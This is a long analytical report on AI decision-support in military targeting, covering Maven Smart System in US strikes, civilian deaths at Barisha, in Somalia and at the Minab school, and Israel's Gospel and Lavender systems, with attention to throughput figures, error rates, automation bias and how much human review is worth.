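A thousand decisions an hour is one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people divide the work evenly, each decision gets 72 seconds of one person's time. If an analyst, a targeting officer and a lawyer all need to look at the same target, they must share those 72 seconds. A commander who personally ruled on all thousand would have 3.6 seconds for each, although staff would presumably dismiss many candidates first.

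The largest figures come from the war with Iran. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, its air campaign that began on 28 February 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Pigman cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign was three weeks old. Department users also consumed 20 billion tokens a day, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, so this figure shows heavy use of the models but not its purpose.

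Manson has reported that the campaign used Maven, but she told Hendrix that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". An air force's daily total also depends on how many aircraft and munitions it has, and on the target lists it prepared before the war. No published figure shows how much the software contributed. A thousand strikes in a day is about 42 an hour, so even on the opening day the forces hit targets at a small fraction of the rate at which the software can reportedly recommend them.

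CSIS calls that first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system. According to TechYes' *Project maven military ai katrina manson* (2026), a copy of an article from The Verge, an official similarly told Manson that the technology had taken the United States from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that language models raised this to as many as 5,000. CSIS attributes the fivefold figure to an anonymous official at NGA, who is probably the same person. Neither account explains how anyone measured the gain, and no reported day of the Iran war came close to 5,000 targets.

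All of these figures count targets, staff or elapsed time. They don't measure how often what was hit matched its description in the target file. If one strike in a hundred were a mistake, a force that hit 100 targets a day would make one mistake a day, and a force that hit 1,000 would make ten, even if its staff checked every target just as carefully. This error rate is hypothetical because the United States has not published a real one. The White House said that every target in Iran was a legitimate military one, but Klare notes that The New York Times and other outlets reported the destruction of civilian facilities.

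### Whether the checking keeps up

CSIS says the system can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because people can validate the software's labels within the interface. CSIS infers this from what the interface allows and cites no test of whether the judgements are as good as before.

Cukor said in March 2026 that before these tools existed, staff spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. The percentages are more a complaint than a measurement, but if they were right, an analyst who spent 100 minutes on a target would gather data for 97 and analyse it for 3. If software cuts the gathering to 7 minutes, the analyst can cover ten targets in the same 100 minutes and still spend 3 minutes analysing each. The tenfold gain could therefore be real without any loss of rigour, at least by the old standard of 3 minutes. Another fivefold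 gain would leave 2 minutes per target for gathering and analysis together, so the analyst would have to spend less time on analysis or the language model would have to do some of it.

Moving a target through one system should also reduce copying errors. Probasco describes the older process as manual and open to mistakes at every stage from collecting data to granting permission. Manson gave Hendrix an example of a coordinate error from Afghanistan in 2001. A device that American forces were using to call in a strike ran out of battery, and when it restarted, it reset the coordinates to its own position. The missile hit the Americans. Better software would help with errors of this kind, although in this case the device itself changed the coordinates and nobody noticed.

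Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. Manson also reports that people make the final decision. Most critics don't dispute this, but they worry about how meaningful the approval is. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that it could become "a mere formality".

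Pressure to shorten human review comes partly from the speed of the other steps. If a legal and command review takes ten minutes in a three-hour process, few people will complain about it. Once software has cut everything else to one minute, the same review takes up ten of the eleven minutes, and a commander who wants to go faster has little else to cut. Vision of Humanity warns that people under pressure to meet strike targets may come to treat deliberation as delay and defer to the system's recommendation.

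Stanley's talk gives this worry some support. He complained of pushing AI detections into "workflows that humans were limiting", and one of his nine questions for any AI project is how much it reduces human input. He was talking about whiteboards and slides, though, and said the aim was to make decision-makers better, not to replace them. But if a unit judges its success by elapsed time, an hour spent questioning a target looks as wasteful as an hour spent retyping.

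Some evidence suggests that users don't always accept the system's output. Probasco found that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps switched off algorithms when they noticed the accuracy falling. On another occasion, they saw that a change in the weather had made an algorithm worse and got the developers to improve it. But these soldiers were unusually well placed to notice problems, because they had helped develop the system in 90-day cycles with engineers working beside them. A staff officer who opened an account during the Iran war probably knew much less about when to distrust it.

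Kevin Baker, a technology historian quoted by TechYes, thinks that in the American strike on a school in Minab, the speed deserves more attention than any mistake by a chatbot. Manson told Hendrix that for outsiders to judge whether the vetting is adequate, the armed forces would have to disclose how long they take over each decision and how many separate sources they use to corroborate each target. Some of this information may already exist, because people have told her that every piece of data in the system carries a tag that would let an investigator trace it. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Pigman on how Maven performed in Iran.

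### A permanent programme

On 9 March 2026, the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven Smart System become a program of record by the end of September. This means an approved acquisition with its own place in the Pentagon's budget, which makes its funding more secure. Another part of Project Maven had already become a program of record at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and Vision of Humanity probably confused the two when it dated the platform's status to 2023. The department asked for $2.3 billion in its 2027 budget for the platform and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network.

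Feinberg's memo also moved oversight of the platform from NGA to Stanley's office and made the Army responsible for future contracts with Palantir. On 13 November, the Pentagon renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office but left its existing programmes unchanged, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office's job is to get such tools to the forces "at speed and scale". Because it must both supervise the system and spread its use, it is awkwardly placed to tell a commander to slow down. After the renaming, experts urged the office to share as much with the public as it had before, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

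Harper reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that Maven had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January. Many of them have no role in choosing targets. In 2025 the Marine Corps bought a licence covering every marine, according to its announcement, *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025). The Pentagon has also extended the system to logistics, supply, readiness and budgeting data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). NATO signed a contract for its own version on 25 March 2025.

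The language models are changing too. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, though CSIS found it unclear which of their models, if any, will be used in Maven Smart System. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has promised that the department will never again depend on a single model. Stanley told DefenseScoop that he feared failing to keep up with the forces' "insatiable appetite" for the technology more than he feared the adversary. Having several suppliers protects the department if one withdraws, but two models may propose different targets from the same reports, and staff who have learned where one model tends to go wrong will have to learn this again for the next.

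## Civilian deaths in Barisha, Somalia and Minab, and the part AI played

Most public information about civilian deaths in strikes that involved Maven comes from journalists and casualty monitors working without the military's records. In the best-documented cases, the software did quite different jobs. Near the Syrian village of Barisha, it marked a moving vehicle. Before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, staff used Maven Smart System to work through a long list of targets, but nobody has shown whether the software proposed the school as a target or only held its file.

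### A vehicle that people had missed

In October 2019 Barakat, a Syrian farm labourer and father of five, was getting a lift home from an olive press with two friends. As they drove through Barisha, American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, about 300 metres away. Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that helicopters arrived and the attack came without warning. The attack killed his friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, blew off his right arm and partly disabled his left hand.

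Maven's part in this became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a non-profit that records civilian harm in war, compares Manson's account with Barakat's. In Manson's account, most American surveillance was trained on the compound when Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack. Shabibi infers that Barakat was in this vehicle, which is reasonable, but only an official record of the engagement could confirm it.

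The American military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results, so outsiders can't check whether the reviewers thought the men were fighters, doubted Barakat's account of the attack, or reached their conclusion for some other reason.

The software found a vehicle that people had overlooked, and any test of the kind described earlier would score the detection as correct. But it established only that a vehicle was in a certain place at a certain time. It could not show who was inside, whether they knew about the raid, or whether they were coming to help al-Baghdadi or driving home from work. Answering those questions is part of positive identification, and people had to do this in the middle of a raid.

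A commander in that position has good reason to fear reinforcements, and a vehicle that turns up unnoticed may look more threatening than one the crew has followed for ten minutes. This is conjecture, since the published account leaves out how long the commander had, what else anyone saw, and what the rules of engagement required. But it suggests why a correct box can still lead to a bad decision. If Barakat is right about who was in the vehicle, two labourers died as a result.

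Without Maven, the vehicle might have driven past unseen, or someone might have spotted it a minute later, with even less time to think. The software probably contributed to the attack in that the commander acted on something it had detected, but a person decided what the vehicle's presence meant.

### Somalia before and after December 2017

Shabibi's investigation also tried to establish whether civilians in Somalia became safer or less safe after Maven arrived, which single cases can't show. The Intercept also published the investigation, as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Manson dates the software's arrival at Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed, to December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, so it had records for the two years before and the two years after. The first three rows below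 give figures from a summary of the article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

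Deaths more than tripled, but much of the rise reflects the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike, which rose because a larger share of strikes harmed civilians. Strikes that harmed civilians killed an average of between two and three people in both periods.

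The rise in that share, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), is only weak evidence that each strike became more dangerous to civilians. If the true risk had been the same in both periods, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about one time in four. The increases in strikes and in total deaths are much too large to be due to chance.

Airwars also has to work out which strikes were American. *Appendix A* (2023), which accompanies a paper on the Somali campaign, lists its sources as news reports, military statements, freedom-of-information replies, other monitors and Somali Twitter. United States Africa Command (AFRICOM) had claimed 245 of the 329 likely American strikes on al-Shabaab and al-Qaeda in the data. A United Nations analysis cited by Horn Diplomat counted 74 air strikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017, and described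 only 14 as "US supported". That is far fewer than the 64 in Shabibi's first period, though the dates don't match exactly.

Official figures are no more reliable. When Amnesty International challenged AFRICOM over civilian deaths, the command replied that it had carried out 110 strikes since June 2017 without killing or injuring any civilians, according to Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*. The United States has since confirmed five civilian deaths from its actions in Somalia, while Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates between 91 and 167. A Pentagon investigation published by The Intercept (2023) acknowledged that a 2018 drone strike had killed a woman and a child, and found that those responsible had followed standard procedures.

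The larger difficulty is that other things changed besides Maven. Early in 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, writes that the Pentagon lowered the threshold for drone strikes that year, let less senior commanders approve them and accepted less certainty about civilian casualties. Shabibi acknowledges these changes and adds that the forces used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased strikes and civilian deaths without any software.

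The timing also suggests that the new rules explain the surge in strikes, which Amnesty dates to April 2017, about eight months before Maven arrived. Purkiss (2018), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the number in the year before. The "before" period in the table therefore covers about sixteen months under the old policy and eight under the new one. Starting the comparison in April 2017 would be a fairer test of Maven, but it would leave very few strikes in the "before" period.

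The software may still have contributed to the deaths. Maven was meant to produce more targets and speed up the targeting cycle, so one would expect strikes to rise if it worked. Manson's reporting also suggests that the forces treated Somalia as a place to try things out. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, called it "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars, and Manson writes that the operational risks of making a mistake were lower there. The early models' accuracy in unfamiliar terrain sometimes fell below 10%, although Bot Mutiny notes that the article doesn't apply that figure to Somalia. A bad detector could have led crews to go after the wrong people, or it could have had hardly any effect if crews left it disconnected, as its first users did for a time.

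The military classifies the number of strikes that Maven's algorithms aided, and Shabibi concedes that it is close to impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. His analysis does show that harm to civilians in Somalia rose after the software arrived, according to Airwars' figures. A defender can still argue that looser rules pushed the toll up and that Maven's better detection limited the rise a little. The data neither refute nor support that argument, and a supplier or commander who claims that AI spares civilians should have evidence for it.

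Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Even if that is true of the current platform, it has little bearing on Somalia in December 2017, before Palantir took over from Google.

### What hit the school in Minab

The attack on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on 28 February 2026 is much better documented, and its basic facts are not in serious doubt. Two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds on the first day of the war with Iran. The building was less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

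The number of dead varies by source. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives at least 168, more than 100 of them under twelve, citing UN and Iranian officials. Iranian state media, as reported by KEYT, gave 168 children and 14 adults. Because 168 is the total in one count and the number of children in the other, one of them may be a reporting error. Later reporting based on the Pentagon's inquiry gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The safest statement is probably that more than 150 people died, about 120 of them children. *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war*, from Tehran Times, an Iranian outlet with an obvious interest in the case, says that 26 teachers died, as well as parents who had come to collect their children.

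The Trump administration first tried to blame Iranian forces. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have. By 11 March a preliminary Pentagon assessment had found the United States at fault, an unnamed official told NPR (*Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026). Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, alleged at a briefing that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. A UN fact-finding mission later found no evidence that anyone was using the Minab school for military purposes that day. It concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. Its report is not binding, and the White House dismissed it.

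The US government had not published its own findings on the causes by 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian digest that draws on The Atlantic. The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and an official quoted by KEYT blamed the later delay on failures that went back years and needed further study. In June, senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon handed over the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report back until at least 3 November, the date of the midterm elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

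Everything below about why the missiles went there therefore relies on publicly available satellite images and on anonymous officials whose accounts outsiders cannot check. Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, but some of them may have had reasons to shift the blame.

### How a school stayed on a target list

The building had once been inside the IRGC compound. Amnesty, cited by Livingstone, used satellite images to date the wall that cut it off to between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post, in an analysis reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible in Google Earth images as early as 2017. Pictures from 2018 showed brightly painted structures, a football pitch and markings for children's games.

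The main American military intelligence database continued to list the site as an IRGC facility. According to officials cited in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, a summary of Bloomberg's investigation, an intelligence analyst noticed and recorded changes at the site in 2019. The note went into a separate system that did not feed the database used for targeting. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that analysts looked at the building again in later years, but nobody updated the main entry.

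The New York Times found that targeting officials had also used satellite imagery that was around seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the timeline, because by early 2019, seven years before the strike, the wall had been up for about three years and the football pitch was visible from space. Either the imagery was older than that, or it showed the school and nobody recognised it. Newer imagery would have solved the first problem, while the second only required a more careful look at the imagery they had. The answer is presumably in the unpublished report.

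In March, The New York Times (2026) partly attributed the neglect to the Defense Intelligence Agency's historical priorities, which placed Iran's navy below Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. The order for an overwhelming first assault, with a thousand targets on the opening day, then left less time to finalise them. The Pentagon had also reduced the teams that map civilian surroundings and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. No member of such a team reviewed the Minab site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

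Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that a reviewer with only the target file would have seen a site listed as military for years and images that appeared consistent with that listing. It adds that specialists could have compared older and newer images to look for changes. It is unclear whether anyone asked them to.

### Whether AI had a shown role

Staff at Central Command used Maven Smart System to prepare the target list. People familiar with the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that Maven did in minutes much of the work that used to take hours, including assessing whether each target suited the operation's aims. They also said that some personnel relied on the system too heavily and expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* lists this dependence among the causes the inquiry identified.

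People's trust in the software reportedly contributed to the strike, though this has not been officially confirmed. There is much less evidence that the software chose the school. Zee News says there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on the attack by itself. The New York Times reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other technical tools were to blame. It also reported that Claude, the language model then built into Maven, identifies points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats an earlier claim that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If so, the school might have been one of them, but it might equally have been on a list that people drew up years ago. Any claim that AI picked the school is a guess, because nobody has published the target's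 history.

A Tomahawk flies to a location that people give it, so the weapon did not select the building itself. There is also no sign that a detector mistook the school for a barracks. The error was already in the database in 2019, before Palantir's platform had anything like its present role, and staff working slowly from paper files could have made the same mistake.

Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing indicates its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agree that the government is responsible for the quality of the data. They also told Bloomberg that users can come to expect more of an AI system than was agreed in the contract, which seems to have happened here. Semafor's sources blame humans and Bloomberg's blame overreliance on AI, but the two accounts are compatible. An officer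 who skips a check because he assumes the software has done it makes a human error that he wouldn't have made without the software. This is the less familiar kind of automation bias, in which people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

How much the assumption mattered depends on what staff would have done without it. If they had no time to compare images anyway, the order for a thousand targets is the better explanation, but Maven helped make such an order feasible. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September made the related point that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI.

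### The argument that software could have saved the school

Some targeting experts hope that connecting the military's systems and using more AI could fix such problems, according to a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV. A program might compare every target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person for review. There was a fair amount of public information about the Minab school. Palantir has since added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies people may have missed. A person familiar with the work says the tools have already found some anomalies, without saying how many or how serious.

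This is the most persuasive case for AI as a protection for civilians, because it uses the machine for something people do badly under pressure. Few staffs could recheck a thousand files by hand on the eve of a war. Suppose that five of the thousand are really schools or clinics, and that an automated check flags four of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Staff would have about 54 files to recheck. At twenty minutes each, that is 18 hours of work, or just over an hour for a team of sixteen. Most of the flags would be false alarms, as with the missile launchers described earlier, but here a false alarm would take up twenty minutes and perhaps delay a strike.

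But someone would have to do those 18 hours of work, and the Pentagon had been cutting the people best suited to it. The fifth site would also go forward without a flag, and staff who knew a check had been done would have one more reason not to look. Staff at Central Command had also believed there was a check, but in their case none existed.

The simplest remedy did not require AI. The school might have come off the list years before the war if the analyst's 2019 note had reached the main database, or if a note about changes at a listed site had automatically triggered a human review of the entry. A language model could help by finding relevant remarks scattered across reports, but only in systems it is allowed to read.

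The argument is also stronger for buildings than for people on the move. A school can be recognised by its walls and playground, and it is usually marked on a public map. Barakat's vehicle had no such identifying features, and no database would have shown the ground commander that the men inside were coming from an olive press. More surveillance, or software that traced the vehicle back to where it started, might have helped, but either would have taken time that the commander may not have had.

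### The records that would settle it

An investigator of the Barisha deaths would want the original video with the software's boxes on it and the time each box appeared. The radio traffic would show what the crew told the commander, how long he waited and whether anyone questioned the target. The second review would show what the military believed about the men and why.

For Minab, investigators most need the history of one target file, including who or what first nominated the site, whether any software ranked it, which pictures were attached and when a satellite took them. Access logs could show who opened the file, for how long, and whether anyone looked at a newer image. Investigators should also ask what training Central Command gave its staff about the checks Maven did and didn't perform. Much of this may be recoverable if Maven tags its data as Manson's sources say it does.

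For Somalia, researchers would need a different kind of record, a list of strikes showing which ones used Maven, what it contributed, and which rules and level of approval applied. Even that might not allow a statistical answer, because reliably distinguishing a harm rate of one in seven from one in five would take about 700 strikes with the software and 700 without, several times as many as Airwars has recorded there. In that case, investigators would have to examine each harmful strike to see whether a detection had directed the crew to the wrong person.

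The military may not keep such records for every strike. In February 2024 an American missile in al-Qaim, Iraq, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who had gone outside after hearing a noise in the sky. Press.lv's *Проект Maven* reports that an official said algorithms helped to choose targets for that night's 85 strikes. The military acknowledged that it had probably killed al-Rawi, and it sent his family a letter of condolence, but it later said it could not tell whether it had used AI in that strike.

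Brian Hudson argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. An audit soon after a strike would at least examine the logs while people still remembered what they had seen on the screen. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), the military had evidence almost immediately of what had happened in Minab, but more than 120 days later it had not formally released any findings.

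## Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems, which propose buildings and people

In the strikes described so far, American forces used software to spot a vehicle or to work through a list of sites. In Gaza, the Israeli army also used software to propose people as targets, according to Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. They said the software scored residents on how closely their data resembled that of known militants. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies the most serious parts of the officers' account.

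Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian website, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, covered the Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures, and drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) drew on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated human targets. The Guardian ran its own report, but +972 had shared the officers' accounts with it (Fortune, 2024), so the two reports do not corroborate each other.

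Neither system fires a weapon. Even in the officers' version a person approved the attacks, which makes both of them decision-support systems.

### The Gospel and the supply of buildings

*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, last updated October 2026) describes the Gospel, Habsora in Hebrew, as a system that combines data from many separate collections and suggests physical objects for an analyst to look into. The officers described the suggestions as recommendations to attack targets, including the homes of suspected militants.

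Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-based targeting division produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. The IDF reported striking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day. In 2014 it struck at most 6,231 in 51 days, or about 120 a day. Like the American figures, these totals don't measure accuracy.

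Even if the software correctly linked an office on the tenth floor of a tower to Hamas, people still had to decide whether that justified bringing down the tower. Officers told +972 Magazine that the army attacked "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings, partly to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. By the IDF's count, these made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it hit in the first five days. One former official said any tower could become a target because every building had something of Hamas in it. The IDF says it aims all its strikes at military targets.

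A member of the targeting division said the staff worked quickly from a checklist and their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. This gives analysts little reason to reject a suggested target.

### How a score and a cut-off make a list

The officers said Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be an active militant of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A book by the then commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, gives examples of what could raise a score in such a system, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often.

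Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred from a 2023 lecture by the unit's head of data science that the method is probably positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers give the program data on people whom the army already believes to be militants, and on a far larger group whose status is unknown. The program identifies features that are more common in the first group, then scores everyone in the second by how far they share them. Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the lecture described Lavender itself or another tool built on the same technology.

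The method usually works best when the known examples are typical of the people it is meant to find, and in Gaza they probably weren't. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants, who became most of the names on the list. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the examples also included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Training Lavender on civil defence workers would tend to make it select other rescue workers.

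Somebody must also choose a cut-off, which works like a detector's threshold. The table uses invented figures for a population that contains 30,000 militants.

| Cut-off | People marked | Militants among them | Others among them | Militants missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 12,000 | 11,400 | 600 | 18,600 |
| 80 | 25,000 | 22,500 | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| 70 | 37,000 | 27,750 | 9,250 | 2,250 |

At a cut-off of 80, nine in ten of the people listed are militants. Lowering it to 70 adds 12,000 people, more than half of whom (6,750) are not militants. B. said that in practice officers did attack at a lower threshold on days when they ran short of people with high enough scores, because their superiors kept shouting for more targets. He also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to bring up police officers and civil defence staff. Sylvia (2025), in a Mediterranean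 affairs yearbook, warns that a low enough threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

### Why a person's role is harder to recognise than a truck

An analyst who doubts a box that software has drawn around a vehicle in drone video can check by looking at the vehicle. Membership of an armed group is not visible, so software infers it from behaviour that civilians share. A man may be in a militant's chat group because the two are cousins. Abraham's sources said that Lavender wrongly marked militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

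The war also changed the behaviour the software relied on. About 1.7 million people in Gaza had been displaced by late November 2023, and one source said Palestinians changed phones all the time during the fighting. Frequent changes of phone and address may have been mildly suspicious in 2022, but a year later most of the population was making them. It is unclear whether the engineers corrected for this.

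Under the law of armed conflict, a member of an organised armed group's military wing is a lawful target, and so is a civilian while taking a direct part in hostilities. Someone who helps Hamas in other ways, or left it years ago, may fall into neither group. One of the officers called the boundary vague and asked whether an unpaid helper counted. Human Rights Watch objects that a suspicion score reverses the legal presumption that a person is a civilian. An army could answer that analysts use the score only to decide whom to investigate, and that the presumption holds until they have examined the evidence, but this answer depends on them actually examining it.

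### What the reported figures mean

Four of the six officers said that Lavender marked 37,000 people. B. said that this was the peak and that the number changed with the cut-off. The figure counts people nominated as targets, and nobody has published how many of them the army attacked. Israel put Hamas's membership at about 30,000, but if 90% of the names were right, Lavender had found 33,300 militants. Islamic Jihad members might account for the difference, or the definition of a militant may have been loose.

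About two weeks into the war, according to the sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If 10% of all 37,000 names were wrong, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. With a sample of 300, sampling error alone would put that number between roughly 2,400 and 5,000.

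That calculation assumes that the sample and the full list had the same threshold. If the army took the sample when the threshold was higher, the true number of errors at the peak was probably larger, as the table suggests. The reviewers also needed a way to tell who was a militant. If they relied on the intercepts that had produced the score, or counted a ministry employee as "affiliated", they could have confirmed a mistake. Israel had not been tracking the junior militants whose status the reviewers were supposed to check.

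The 10% is the share of marked people who should not have been marked. It doesn't measure how many militants the software missed, or how likely an ordinary resident was to be wrongly marked. In a population of 2.3 million, 3,700 mistakes would mean that about one in 600 non-militants was wrongly marked.

The figure also excludes errors later in the process. B. said the most common mistake arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. The bomb would then fall on another man's family, even if the system had scored the militant correctly.

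The 20-second figure comes from B.'s account of his own work on junior targets. He used the time to check that the person was a man, often by listening to a voice, because the armed wings have no women in their ranks. This was the only identity check, and it could not detect a civilian man wrongly marked as a target. A separate review of the expected civilian deaths followed before approval.

B. said he did dozens of these checks a day. Fifty would take under 17 minutes, so a lack of time alone is unlikely to explain why they were so short. A hundred analysts working ten-hour days could have spent 20 minutes on each of the 37,000 names in less than two weeks. The targeting division had hundreds of staff, though they had other work. Another officer defended the short checks, saying that junior militants did not merit the manpower and that the army had to live with the software's margin of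 error. Before the war, several people discussed each individual target and a legal adviser signed it off, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which summarises The Guardian's report.

One source said that in the first weeks the army permitted 15 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and another said 20. B. said that the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week and then rose again. The sources said that the army several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander. An American general who helped run the campaign against the Islamic State said that his limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

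These numbers were upper limits. Fifteen deaths for each of 37,000 names would come to 555,000, nearly a quarter of Gaza's population. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites the Gaza Health Ministry's count of more than 72,000 dead in the whole war by February 2026. Most people on the list therefore cannot have died in strikes that killed the maximum number allowed.

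The officers said that the army preferred to strike junior militants at home because its surveillance could easily link a person to a house. Software called "Where's Daddy?" tracked their phones and alerted an officer when they arrived home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm further details. The organisation considers phone location too imprecise to show that a particular person is in a particular place. According to United Nations figures, more than half of the people killed in the first month of the war (6,120) belonged to just 1,340 families. This fits the officers' account of strikes on homes, but it doesn't show which homes the army struck because of Lavender.

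The officers also disagree about timing. One, called E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Others said the automatic use of Lavender's lists began about two weeks into the war, and that all the people on them were added to the tracking software some weeks later. If E. is right, the army may never have pursued the full 37,000. By the end of the war's first two weeks, Gaza's authorities had counted the bodies of about 3,000 children, women and elderly men, so the decision to trust the lists cannot explain the early deaths.

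### The Israeli military's account

The IDF told The Guardian in April 2024 that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. In an account updated in October 2026, the IDF also says that staff regularly update the database and verify its data.

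In that account, an analyst who receives a suggestion from the Gospel must independently examine its basis, and an authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. Being in Lavender's database is not enough to make someone a target. An operational commander, not an analyst, weighs legal, humanitarian and operational considerations and decides whether to strike. The commander's staff must assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike separately, never by category. The IDF says the tools make analysts better informed and less likely to err.

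The army also "outright rejects" having any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. It says that most of its munitions are precision-guided, and that aircraft dropping unguided bombs calculate the release point to achieve high precision. The officers had said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save the more expensive guided ones. Both statements about the bombs could be true, since junior targets were only part of the campaign.

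Much of the IDF's account describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. Both can be true, because officers may not follow a standing order to examine every target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary that compares the two accounts, notes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. In November 2023, the IDF's spokesperson said that the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace".

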